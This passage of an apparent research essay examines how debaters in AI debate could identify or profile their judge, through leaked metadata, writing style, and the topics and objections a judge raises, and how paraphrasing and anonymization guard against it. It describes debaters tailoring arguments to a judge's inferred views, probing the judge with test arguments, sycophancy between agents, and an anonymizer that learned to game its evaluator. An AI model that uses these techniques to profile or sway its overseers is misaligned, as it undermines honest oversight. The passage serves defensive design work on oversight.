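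The paper doesn't report how often the guesses were right. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023), in *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, released files from the project, so the success rate could still be calculated if these include the form responses. That rate would need careful interpretation, because the question combined knowing with guessing, and the team asked debaters to work at set times each week, so some may have known who was judging without any help from the interface. The participants were also colleagues who met regularly to review their debates, whereas an AI debater normally has no prior contact with its judge.

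A high success rate would also only show that debaters could identify the judge. In debates about these stories, knowing the judge's politics or morals would rarely have helped a debater win.

### Removing labels between debating agents

*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2026) reports an experiment that removed identity labels from AI debate to hide the agents from one another, rather than to hide a judge from the debaters. It studied multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the system then combines the results. The aim is a more accurate joint answer, so no model is trying to win over a separate judge.

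In the usual setup, each agent's prompt marks which earlier answer was its own and which came from a peer. An agent may then defer to its peer regardless of what the peer wrote, or cling to its own answer. The researchers call these sycophancy and self-bias, and to prevent them, they show the same answers without the labels. They model each revision as a Bayesian update in which an agent gives one weight to its own answer and another to its peer's. Without labels, the agent has no basis for treating the two differently, so the weights become equal and only its beliefs about the question determine which answer it favors.

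To measure the effect of the labels, the researchers defined an Identity Bias Coefficient, which is an agent's tendency to side with its peer over itself, minus the part due to its beliefs. A positive value indicates sycophancy and a negative one self-bias. Across several models and benchmarks, identity bias was widespread, and sycophancy was far more common than self-bias.

This is good evidence that a label can change what a model does even when the arguments stay the same. Researchers could adapt the design to judges by running the same debate with and without a field such as the judge's occupation and comparing what the debaters write. Its weakness is that removing a label may not remove the knowledge. The equal weights in *When Identity Skews Debate* depend on an agent being unable to tell which answer is its own. A model that recognises its own phrasing could still favour or discount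 it, just as a debater could recognise a judge whose name the software had removed.

### When the software gives the names away

All these measures rely on software, which can have bugs. In November 2025, a flaw exposed the names of anonymous reviewers on OpenReview, the platform that many AI conferences use for peer review. Peer review resembles debate in that authors argue for their papers in front of reviewers whose names they aren't supposed to know, and an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

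The worst-hit conference was ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* reports that the flaw was in OpenReview's API, which programs use to request data from the site. Even when a web page hid a reviewer's name, anyone who sent the right request to the API could get it. This matters for AI debaters because an AI agent with tools may well use an API where a person would look at a page.

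OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour after ICLR learned of it on 27 November, but someone had already copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference. The next morning the organizers found that a commenter had publicly named reviewers on 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and there were signs of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* adds that reviewers had felt pressure to change their scores, and that the flaw had existed since the start of the discussion period, three weeks before the mass copying.

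The organizers couldn't make the names secret again, so they froze the discussion, returned every review and score to its state before the discussion began, and assigned new area chairs to undo whatever the leak might have influenced. They later found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to earlier years. A debate operator could attempt the same recovery only with a saved copy of each debater from before the leak. Deleting the exposed names would not be enough, since training on verdicts after the leak might already have taught the debater how to use those names.

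The harm from a leak also depends on when it happens. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, a statement by the organizers of another large AI conference, described the incident as exposing identities across many conferences. Yet the effect on ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for language technology conferences, was small. According to its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), reviewers had finalized nearly all their reviews by then, so few could have been influenced. The leak exposed a chair's identity on nine papers, and the organizers replaced those chairs as a precaution, though they had no evidence that the authors had made the requests. They also promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers whose earlier reviewers had been exposed, because an old leak becomes useful again when the same people meet a second time. An exposed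 judge who returned to the pool would pose the same problem.

Outside suppliers may hold judges' details too. *OpenAI Breach Alert* (Constantinescu, 2025) reported that in the same month an intruder took data linked to the accounts of some OpenAI API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company. OpenAI said its own systems were not affected. An operator that removes every judge metadata field from its prompts may still be sending judges' account details to an analytics company, and a debater with web access could find them if they were later published.

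HotCRP, another reviewing platform, reported a breach in its *Security notice 202601* (2026). An attacker used a flaw in its API to download the files of about 500 papers submitted to a security conference, but could not see who had written or reviewed them. A debate operator can try to keep judges' identities similarly hidden by storing the record of who judges which debate in a separate database that the debate software has no permission to read.

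## Writing style and the paraphrasing of judges' questions

A fixed form hides a judge's wording by ruling out most of what the judge could say. To keep free text, an operator can have a separate model rewrite each comment before the debaters see it. This works well unless the debaters can identify the judge from the point the comment makes.

### How style gives a writer away

Stylometry is the study of writing habits that stay much the same whatever the subject. The most useful habits often go unnoticed. Function words such as "the", "of", "but" and "which" depend little on the topic, so a person tends to use them at similar rates across subjects. Sentence length and punctuation also tend to stay similar. Spelling and dialect can show where someone learned to write, and register (how formal the writing is) can hint at their age or profession. A judge who writes "whilst", rarely uses a comma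 and ends questions with "no?" gives the debaters three cues about their identity that don't depend on the issue being debated.

Software can compare these habits in two ways. Older programs count function words, punctuation marks and short runs of characters, then look for the known author with the closest counts. Newer ones use a neural network trained to turn texts by the same person into similar lists of numbers.

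### Recognising a person and guessing a group

To recognise a particular judge, a debater needs earlier writing by that judge for comparison, usually a fair amount of it. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an experiment by Bao and Carpuat on Reddit comments, in which software ranked the right author in its top eight only 2% of the time when given one comment, but 93% of the time when given 16. In their own Reddit collection, Ma and colleagues matched one set of posts from an account to another set from the same account, among 250 accounts. With eight posts in each set, the right account was in the top eight every time, compared with 3.2% of the time for random guessing.

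A judge who comments once in each of three rounds writes only three short comments, which may not be enough for a debater to recognise the judge by style. Over six debates there would be 18 comments, but the debater could combine them only if it could tell that they came from the same judge. Using a new random identifier for every debate therefore also protects against style recognition, because it keeps the samples small.

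A debater can guess a judge's group without having read anything by that judge before. General knowledge of English is enough to connect a single use of "programme" with Britain or the Commonwealth. Most cues to a judge's outlook are weaker. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict writers' traits from single texts. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most members of a group and is usually right when it names that group. The classifiers scored 0.664 for political party, compared with 0.490 for a random baseline. Such predictions are far from certain, but even weak cues are useful to a debater because learning a judge's view takes far less information than learning their name.

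These classifiers used people's words as well as their writing habits, so their scores mix style with subject matter. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) considered inferences from style alone brittle in practice. Most of what a language model can infer about a stranger from a short text probably comes from its content rather than its style.

### Recognising an AI judge

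AI judges also have writing habits, and these are easier to detect than most people's. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell five chat models apart, using 10,000 responses from each. On another 1,000 responses from each, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the team asked four smaller open models for plain text without lists or bold type, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Accuracy was about 50% with just the first token (a word or part of a word) and improved little beyond 256 tokens, or roughly 180 words.

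An ordinary debater hasn't had that training. Choi and colleagues, whose experiment on answering a named judge was described earlier, also tested whether language models can identify one another unaided. A model read a single response by another model and chose that model's family, such as GPT or Claude, from a list. The responses covered mathematics, code, article summaries, general conversation, political questions and moral situations.

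Models recognised their own family best, many of them more than 90% of the time, but part of this may be a tendency to name their own family. In mathematics, GPT models scored far higher on their own family than on any other, yet their F1 was only 0.37. With five equally common families, a model that always answered "GPT" would identify every GPT response but score 0.33, because four in five of its answers would be wrong.

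Identifiers were more than twice as accurate on familiar models, scoring 33.8% on models released before their training data ended and 14.9% on models released later. If the list offered all five families in the study, random guessing would score about 20%, so the identifiers had no useful knowledge of the newer models. Reasoning models recognised unfamiliar families somewhat better than other models did, with F1 scores 2 to 6.5 percentage points higher.

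An operator could act on this by choosing a judge from a different family than the debaters, released after their training cutoff. The second condition can be hard to meet in AI debate, which usually pairs strong debaters with a weaker judge, because the weaker model is often the older one. The protection also might not last, because a debater that reads one judge's comments over thousands of training rounds is more like the classifier that Sun and colleagues trained than a model seeing its first response. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly a debater in training would close the gap between 33.8% and 97.1%.

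The traits that identify a model also vary. According to Choi and colleagues, other models recognized the GPT family mainly by its style and way of reasoning, while expressed preferences on moral and political questions were more useful for identifying Claude than other families. Rewriting can disguise a judge's style, but its preferences are part of what its comments mean. An AI judge that returns only a verdict avoids this problem during the debate because the debaters have no comments to read.

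### How a paraphrasing step works

The judge types a comment into the debate software, which sends it to a separate model, the paraphraser. The paraphraser needs the comment and perhaps the debate so far, to work out what a phrase like "that last point" refers to. It doesn't need the judge's name or profile, and leaving them out is safer because anything in its prompt could end up in the rewrite.

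The software then compares the rewrite with the original. One method turns both texts into lists of numbers and calculates their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. Another uses a language model to check that the rewrite keeps every request in the original and adds nothing. If the rewrite fails, the paraphraser tries again. After several failures, the software should ask the judge to reword the question. It should never send the original, because the comments that are hardest to paraphrase are likely to be the most distinctive.

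Both debaters receive the same approved text, and the original goes into a record they can't open. The paraphraser also has to be independent of the debaters. If one model did both jobs and kept any memory between them, it would have access to the judge's original wording while debating.

Researchers have tried simpler tools. According to *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (2025), early programs swapped synonyms and expanded contractions, which often damaged the text's grammar and coherence. Others used back-translation, translating a text into another language and back. This changed the style effectively but could alter the meaning and make the phrasing sound unnatural.

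### Light rewording and a house style

An operator using a language model can ask it to reword the comment, or to rewrite every comment in one house style. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared these instructions on posts by ten bloggers and short Google reviews by nine people. It also tested a third approach, in which the model read five texts by the author, described their tone, vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length, and then removed those habits. A classifier trained on the original texts then predicted the author of each rewrite. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the similarity of the rewrites to the originals.

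| Version of the text | Blogs: author F1 | Blogs: similarity | Reviews: author F1 | Reviews: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 1.00 | 76.8 | 1.00 |
| Light rewording | 36.6 | 0.75 | 29.4 | 0.79 |
| Neutral house style | 24.1 | 0.69 | 22.6 | 0.75 |
| Style description of the author | 26.0 | 0.70 | 20.8 | 0.71 |

Light rewording left much of the author's style in place. Asking for a neutral style removed more of it but made the rewrites somewhat less similar to the originals. Describing each author's habits first made little further difference to how well the rewrites hid the author, though Khan, He and colleagues report that it kept more of the blogs' informative content. The neutral style looks like the better choice for a debate operator, because the other approach requires a collection of each judge's writing and a written description of their habits, which would give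 a debater what they need to recognise the judge if it leaked.

The choice of paraphrasing model can matter more than the instruction. The figures in the table come from a small Llama model. When the team gave the style descriptions to MiniCPM, another small model, the author F1 for blogs fell only to 49.5, so MiniCPM hid the writer's identity less well than Llama did with light rewording. MiniCPM also stayed closer to the original text, with a similarity of 0.82.

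The results in the table overstate how well rewriting hides an author, because the classifier was not trained on rewritten text. A debater sees only rewrites, so it can learn a judge's style only from them. When Khan, He and colleagues retrained the classifier on rewritten reviews, its F1 rose from about 21 to 35. That is less than half of the original score of 77, but still above the score of about 11 expected from random guessing among nine authors.

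Adding random noise to the choice of words can provide a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much the output can depend on any one input. Strict settings lowered the author F1 for blogs to about 7 but ruined the text, raising perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage, from 41 to almost 8,800. With looser settings, F1 was back at 58 or more. This method is not much use here because a judge's question has to be readable.

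### Several rewrites by the same judge

Several paraphrased comments from the same judge may together reveal who wrote them, even if each one hides its author well on its own. For example, a paraphraser that usually keeps the order of a judge's points leaves a faint pattern that becomes clearer as comments accumulate.

Ma and colleagues designed a system to prevent this. It reduces each post to a more abstract version, generates several candidate rewrites, and chooses among them based on the whole collection, favouring rewrites that make an author's posts less like each other and more like other people's. In a test with 250 Reddit authors, an attacker given one post had the right account in its top eight 2.9% of the time, about the same as chance. In a collection of blogs, also with 250 authors, an attacker given sixteen posts succeeded 61.4% of the time against the new system, compared with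 83.6% and 94.0% against two earlier methods that treated each post separately.

A debate operator couldn't use this system in full, because it needs all the texts at once and a judge's comments arrive one at a time. The paraphraser could still compare each new rewrite with the judge's earlier ones and avoid repeating their patterns. But if the debaters can link a judge's comments across many debates, even a good paraphraser will only slow them down.

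### Rewriting against a model that guesses

An operator can show the paraphraser which details reveal something about the writer, instead of giving it a general instruction. Staab and colleagues did this with a pair of language models. The first reads the text, guesses the writer's personal attributes, and explains its reasons. The second edits the details that led to those guesses. The two models repeat these steps on the edited text until the first can't infer anything or a set number of rounds has passed.

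The team tested the method on Reddit comments grouped by author, with no more than about 700 words for each. The attributes were age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of them correctly from the original comments, and still guessed 66.3% after a commercial tool from Microsoft had blanked out names, places and similar details. Three rounds of guessing and editing lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 45.3%, and five rounds lowered it to 41.6%. Using a model only to paraphrase the text helped little, because it reworded the revealing details instead of removing them.

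GPT-4 hid less in five rounds of editing the comments without seeing any guesses than in two rounds with them.

Broad facts about a writer proved harder to hide than precise ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name a writer's city only 1.3% of the time but their country 46.1% of the time. This is a problem for blinding, because the facts that help a debater tailor its arguments are mostly broad. For example, a debater may gain something from knowing that a judge is British and retired, but little from knowing that the judge lives in Leeds.

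Each round also removed some meaning. In a separate study, 50 people rated how well edited versions of synthetic comments kept the original meaning, on a scale where 1 means fully. The average was 0.79 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Readability stayed at about 0.9, so a judge or operator who only glanced at the result would probably not notice the lost meaning.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, extended this approach by training a small model that anonymizes text and also tries to infer the writer's attributes from the anonymized version. They tested it on synthetic comments, using one stronger model both to guess the same kinds of attributes and to score how much meaning survived.

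| Version of the text | Attributes guessed correctly | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase only | 53.8% | 0.85 |
| Guess-and-edit rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 |

The bottom row would be useless in a debate. Debaters can't tell what the judge wants to know from a question that has lost more than half its meaning, and an operator could get the same privacy by simply not forwarding the question.

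During GRASP's development, one version of the training penalised the anonymizer only when the guessing model was right. The anonymizer then learned to leave revealing details in place and reword them just enough to cause a wrong guess. On a harder set of texts, much of this rewording failed to mislead the stronger model used for the final test, which guessed 43.0% of the attributes correctly, compared with 37.7% with the standard version of GRASP. The same could happen in debate if the operator tests a paraphraser against a guessing model weaker than the debaters.

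The judges' privacy is a good reason to run the paraphraser on the operator's own machines, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that guess-and-edit methods are prone to "utility collapse" on smaller local models, meaning that the text stops being useful. GRASP's training includes a minimum usefulness score and a limit on changes in length, because without the length limit the model learned to return almost no text.

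### Political and moral cues after rewriting

None of those tests covered the attributes that matter most for tailoring. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh list political views among the things their system has not been tested on, and Staab and colleagues did not include political views in their eight attributes.

Sourati and colleagues did look at politics and morals, though they were studying the effects of using AI to polish writing, not ways to hide a writer's identity. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrite texts by people whose traits were known. The instructions were ordinary ones, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar, which is close to light rewording. The team then tested the rewritten texts with classifiers trained on the originals.

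After the rewriting, the classifiers' F1 for political party fell from 0.664 to 0.591, against a random baseline of 0.490. Their lead over the baseline therefore shrank from 0.174 to 0.101, about 58% of its original size. For moral values, F1 fell from 0.640 to 0.578, against a baseline of 0.521, which left about 48% of the lead. For age, only about 15% of the lead remained.

These figures probably understate what a debater could still learn, because the classifiers had trained only on original text. The rewriting also made the classifiers more likely to label an author a Democrat, even when the author was a Republican. A debater that didn't account for this shift would make the same mistake and might tailor its arguments to the wrong outlook. But a debater that trains on the outcomes can easily correct for a consistent shift. If nearly every judge reads like a Democrat after paraphrasing,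 it can learn to treat that as normal and look for smaller differences.

The team also checked which individual cues survived paraphrasing. People who care strongly about purity, meaning keeping body and soul from degradation, used more religious words, and this link was as strong after paraphrasing as before. The link between loyalty and words about friends was no longer statistically significant. A paraphraser can't remove religion from a question about religion, but it can safely change "mates" to "friends" and may even drop the word.

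### One question, two rewrites

An invented example shows where the line falls. In a debate on assisted dying, a judge writes:

> Whilst I take the point about choice, who's to say gran won't feel she OUGHT to go, so as not to be a burden?? Life's a gift, surely, not ours to hand back!

A light rewording might read:

> While I accept the point about choice, who is to say that Gran won't feel she ought to go so that she isn't a burden? Surely life is a gift, and not ours to hand back.

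In a neutral house style it could become:

> Please explain how the law would protect an elderly person who feels pressure to die in order to spare their family. Please also respond to the objection that people have no right to end their own lives.

| Cue in the original | Light rewording | House style |
|---|---|---|
| "Whilst", which suggests a British writer | Gone | Gone |
| Capitals and a double question mark | Gone | Gone |
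| "Gran", which is informal and perhaps personal | Stays | Gone |
| "Surely", which shows that the judge agrees with the objection | Stays | Gone |
| Life as a gift, a phrase with religious overtones | Stays | Gone |
| Worry about pressure on old people | Stays | Stays |
| Objection to people ending their own lives | Stays | Stays |

The light paraphrase removes the cues to where the judge comes from but keeps nearly all the cues to what the judge thinks. Paraphrasing in the house style hides the judge's views much better, since the phrase "the objection that" no longer shows whether the judge shares the objection. Two cues remain because they are part of what the judge is asking, and removing them would change the question.

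Suppose that in the earlier pool of 100 judges, the 60 with view A support legal assisted dying and the 40 with view B oppose it, and that 10% of the A judges and 30% of the B judges would raise the objection about ending one's own life. A B judge is three times as likely to raise it, so when the debater sees the objection, the odds of A fall from 1.5 to 0.5 and the probability of B rises to 67%. Paraphrasing the question into perfectly neutral prose would not change this estimate, because it depends on the objection rather than its wording.

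### When the paraphraser gets it wrong

The house-style version also mistakenly turns the judge's point into a claim about rights. The judge said that life is a gift, which is a claim about what people owe to whoever or whatever gave it. The debater in favour of assisted dying may now argue from personal freedom and the law, and its opponent may defend the legal position, but neither would be answering the judge's question, even if both argued well.

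Debate normally relies on each side to catch the other's errors, but neither can catch this one because both have read the same faulty paraphrase and not the judge's original question. When both debaters ignore the judge's point, the judge may conclude that neither has an answer to it, or penalize whichever side it seemed to threaten. The paraphraser's mistake then affects the verdict and, if the verdict is also used as a training signal, the debaters.

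Making text neutral often changes its emphasis. In an example from Khan, He and colleagues, a blogger's "interesting article on human stupidity" became an "intriguing piece about human behavior patterns". The new wording hides the writer's sharp tongue, but it also hides the subject of the article. If a judge asked whether a policy was stupid and the debaters read a question about behaviour patterns, they would have no reason to defend the policy.

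An automatic check can easily miss this. Khan, He and colleagues point out that a similarity score may remain high when a rewrite drops rare words, which often carry the most information. If a judge asks whether a safeguard works for people with dementia and the rewrite mentions people with health conditions, most of the sentence is unchanged but the difficult part of the question is gone. Paraphrasers can also add content. In the GRASP tests, a judge model scored each rewrite for freedom from invented content (1 was the best score). The plain paraphraser got 0.75, and Claude's edited versions got 0.89.

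The shifts that Sourati and colleagues measured run the same way in text after text, so they do not even out over many debates the way random errors tend to. Besides making authors look more Democratic, the rewrites made them look to the classifiers older, more concerned with morality and less empathetic. Debaters trained on such rewrites might learn to write for the kind of judge the rewrites suggest. No one seems to have tested for this, but if it happened, paraphrasing would lead debaters to tailor their arguments to an imaginary judge instead of the real ones.

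The judge is the best person to catch these mistakes, and can do so before the debaters see anything. The software can show the judge each rewrite with buttons to accept it or ask for another. It shouldn't let the judge edit the text, because edits would bring back the judge's style. In the example, a judge who saw the sentence about rights would probably reject it, and the next version might be a request to respond to "the view that life is a gift". That would restore the judge's meaning, but also one of the cues that the first version had removed.

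## What the judge's choice of topics gives away

Even a perfect paraphrase has to keep the content of the judge's request, because debaters need it to answer. They can therefore always use that content as a clue to who the judge is.

The subject of a question is one clue about the judge. A judge who asks how a new law would affect church-run hospices may well be religious. The objection a judge presses is often a better clue, since people tend to press the objections they find convincing. The topics a judge ignores can also be informative. If one side opens with the sanctity of life and the judge comments only on safeguards and costs, the judge probably wasn't persuaded by that opening.

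The debate question is also a clue if the judge wrote it or picked it from a list. Someone who asks whether the law can protect dying people from pressure has shown which risk worries them.

Some topics reveal much more than others. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), a paper on what people's use of AI tools reveals about them, grades such clues on three levels. A direct clue points to a specific trait, as when someone uses a Quran assistant. An indicative clue points only to a broad class. For example, a general medical consultation suggests an illness, but not which one. Clues on the lowest level have no reliable link to the trait. A judge's questions about a moral issue will mostly be indicative clues, and occasionally direct ones.

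### What one question is worth

In the assisted-dying example, 6 of the 60 judges who support legalisation (view A) and 12 of the 40 who oppose it (view B) would object to people ending their own lives. Seeing this objection therefore raises the probability that the judge holds view B from 40% to 67%.

The other 82 judges don't raise the objection, and 54 of them hold view A, so silence raises the probability of A from 60% to 66%. A debater that guesses B after the objection and A after silence is right for 12 + 54 = 66 judges in 100, compared with 60 if it ignores whether the judge objects. The average leak is small, about 0.05 bits, but the debater correctly guesses the view of 12 of the 18 judges who raise the objection.

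These rates of 10% and 30% are invented, and no published study appears to have measured them among debate judges. The real rates could be closer together, because a careful judge may press an objection they reject to see whether their own side can answer it. If A judges did this often enough to raise the objection as frequently as B judges, the objection would not help the debaters tell the two apart. Further questions may also add less information than the first, since a judge who asks about the sanctity of life and then about doctors' consciences may be expressing one religious concern twice.

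### Guessing a party from everyday discussion

There is good evidence that language models can infer political leanings from what people discuss, though it comes from online forums. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and a much smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 22,265 arguments from Debate.org, where members debated subjects from politics to music. The arguments came from 3,511 members who had stated their party, 1,776 Republicans and 1,735 Democrats.

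The team also collected up to 100 recent comments from each of about 2,000 Reddit users. Reddit users don't declare a party, so the team chose people whose comments were well received in a large conservative forum or a large Democratic one, and left out those people's comments in the two forums. To check this method, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two forums and guessed which side each came from. Their majority vote was right 92% of the time.

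Each model read one text at a time, guessed which party the writer supported and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. On Debate.org, a text was everything one person wrote in one debate. On Reddit, where most comments are very short, it was everything one person wrote in one forum.

Lee and colleagues scored the guesses with F1, the measure from the earlier tests on writers' traits, which combines precision and recall. For Republicans, precision is the share of people labelled Republican who really are, and recall is the share of all Republicans whom the model labels correctly. The formula is:

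F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model labels 100 people Republican and is right about 60, its precision is 0.6. If there were 80 Republicans in total, its recall is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, and its F1 is 0.67. The team calculated F1 for each party and averaged the two scores. When the parties are equally common and the model errs equally often on both, this average equals the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.65 means about 65 of every 100 guesses were right.

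| What GPT-4o read | F1 on Debate.org | F1 on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any subject | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| A person's non-political texts, combined | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A person's political texts, combined | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Llama did worse from one text on any subject, with 0.619 on Debate.org and only 0.534 on Reddit.

Some texts labelled non-political contained politics. After the team removed these with a trained classifier and repeated the test on half of the users, GPT-4o still scored 0.670 per person on Debate.org and 0.722 on Reddit. Some of the Reddit result therefore probably came from political remarks in forums about other topics, but most of the lead over chance remained.

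### Which subjects reveal most

Religion was almost as revealing as politics. GPT-4o scored 0.742 per person from Debate.org texts on religion, 0.698 from those on science and 0.687 from those on health, and scored lower from those on sports, music, fashion and films. It guessed better from subjects that were closer in meaning to politics, and from those that attracted many of the same people. This is a problem for blinding on value questions. A debate about assisted dying, for example, involves health, religion and law, so nearly everything a judge might ask falls among the more revealing subjects.

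The models gained little from most ordinary words, such as "foods" in health debates or "car" in car forums. They were more confident, and more often right, about texts that contained words like "abortion", "climate" or "Tesla". Republicans and Democrats used "abortion" about equally often in health debates, so the word alone could not have revealed the writer's party. GPT-4o must have relied on what the writer said about abortion. A paraphraser that replaced the word with a neutral synonym would not have removed that clue.

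Lee and colleagues didn't separate content from writing style, so style may account for part of the scores. But a writer's style carries over from one subject to another, so the large differences between subjects suggest that content accounts for much of the scores.

### Why several texts help

Combining texts helps because a person's writing contains many weak or misleading cues and a few strong ones. Lee and colleagues tried a plain majority vote over a person's texts, a vote weighted by confidence, and a vote among only the texts the model was most confident about. This third method usually worked best. On Reddit, people had written in 21 non-political forums on average, but the method used only 2.4 of each person's texts and raised F1 from 0.606 to 0.799.

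So a judge can't make up for one revealing question by asking ten bland ones, because a debater can ignore the bland ones. If all the questions are bland, though, the debater may learn little about the judge. GPT-4o's guesses were close to chance on the texts it was least confident about, while its F1 score was above 0.8 on those it was most confident about. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) asked a chatbot to infer people's political views from their conversations with it. In one example, the chatbot replied that the person had mentioned no political topics or values and that it had no basis for a guess.

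### From party to view

A score of 0.750 corresponds to being right three times in four, or a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, the same as for the invented objection about assisted dying. A guess from one non-political text scores 0.619, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. In the pool of 100 judges, such a guess pointing to B would raise the probability of B from 40% to 52%.

However, these are guesses about party, and a debater needs the judge's view on the question. Suppose that the two parties are equally common and 80% of each holds its typical view. A debater that is right about the party 75% of the time and assumes the typical view will be right about the view only 65% of the time:

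0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

A question about the issue itself can skip this step, because it bears on the view directly.

The political leanings of the people in the study were probably easier to infer than most judges' would be. The Debate.org members had chosen to state their party, and the Reddit users were active in partisan forums. People on both sites mostly gave their own opinions, whereas a judge may only ask for information. The study also covered only English text and American parties.

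But newer models could well do better. The version of GPT-4o in the study dates from August 2024. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and whether a person or an AI had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o got both right for 27% of documents, and Claude Fable 5.2, a 2026 model from Anthropic, for 91%. That doesn't measure political inference, but it makes GPT-4o a poor guide to what current models can find in a text. Also, neither of the models that Lee and colleagues tested had practised political inference, whereas a debater trained on verdicts would get practice at it.

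A debater may make such guesses without being told to. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes how language models form an implicit picture of a user from the user's wording and the content the user provides, then tailor their answers to it.

### Naming a person from what they say

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a harder task, identifying people from what they write under a pseudonym. Broadly, the models summarised what people had revealed about themselves and looked for a known person or another account that matched. They relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

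To check its matches, the team either used people whose identities were already public and removed the direct identifiers, or split one person's posts into two profiles and tried to rejoin them. The system could decline to answer. Precision is the share of its answers that were right, and recall is the share of all the people sought that it matched correctly. Requiring higher precision leaves fewer matches.

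| Task | People sought | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to an account on Hacker News, a technology forum | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier posts to later ones, with a year's gap | about 5,000 | about 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| Match a Reddit user's film reviews in different forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

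An older statistical method reached only 0.1% on the first task at either level of precision, and 0.4% or less on the second. In another test, a model with web access looked for the real names of 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the rest. The team also tried transcripts of interviews with scientists about their use of AI. Anthropic had removed some details from these transcripts before publication. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the model appeared to identify nine, though the team could check these only by hand.

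These rates probably overstate the danger to a typical pseudonymous user. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page make little effort to hide their identity, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would.

The system identified people much more easily when they had shared more. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the film reviewers who had mentioned a single film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The number of candidates mattered less. Recall on the LinkedIn task was 55.2% with 89,000 candidates and 82.0% with 100. The higher recall with fewer candidates is a concern for debate operators, whose judge pools may be no larger than 100.

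As with writing style, a debater needs a known identity to match against before it can name the judge, but it can infer the judge's views from general knowledge of who tends to ask what. Lermen and colleagues describe deanonymization as building a profile of a person and then matching it to a known identity. If the profile includes the judge's politics or religion, a debater that fails to find a match has still learned what it needs to tailor its arguments. An operator who tests only whether debaters can name the judge would conclude that hiding the judge's identity had worked.

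### A few short questions

A judge's comments in one debate provide much less text than those experiments used. In the test on earlier and later Reddit posts, each half of a user's history contained at least 100 comments. Three questions about assisted dying would rarely mention the judge's town, job and hobbies, and they depend partly on what the debaters have just argued.

The closest measurements for short texts come from conversations with chatbots. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to link each anonymous conversation to a user whose earlier conversations were known. They used two collections, in which the median conversation contained 45 and 58 words from the user. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 10% of unknown users, they correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of the known users in a collection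 of programmers' chats, but for only about 10% in a collection of general chats.

The programmers were probably easier to link because they kept returning to the same projects. The team had already removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and repository names. The linking changed little when every message was rewritten in a formal style, or when a tool replaced identifying details and removed quirks such as emoji. A judge who keeps raising the same concern could be linked across debates in much the same way, even with a new random identifier each time.

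A single comment can be enough to identify a well-known writer. Desai and colleagues gave models one anonymous text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 unpublished reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Peer reviews are a fair comparison for judges' comments because a reviewer also reads an argument and decides which weaknesses to press. But reviews are usually much longer than judges' comments, and length seems to matter. In a smaller set, the model named the writers of 68% of ordinary reviews and 31% of senior reviewers' shorter summaries, though only two people wrote those summaries.

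The model's success depended on how much of the person's writing it had probably seen in training. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown to it. Most judges who aren't published writers would therefore be fairly safe from being identified this way. Paraphrasing only partly protected well-known authors, because clues in the content remained.

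A judge's questions are also more revealing than ordinary posts in two ways. They all concern the issue in dispute, while most online posts don't, and the debater can influence what the judge writes. For example, a debater might open with both a religious and a secular argument, see which one the judge asks about, and build the rest of its case on that one.

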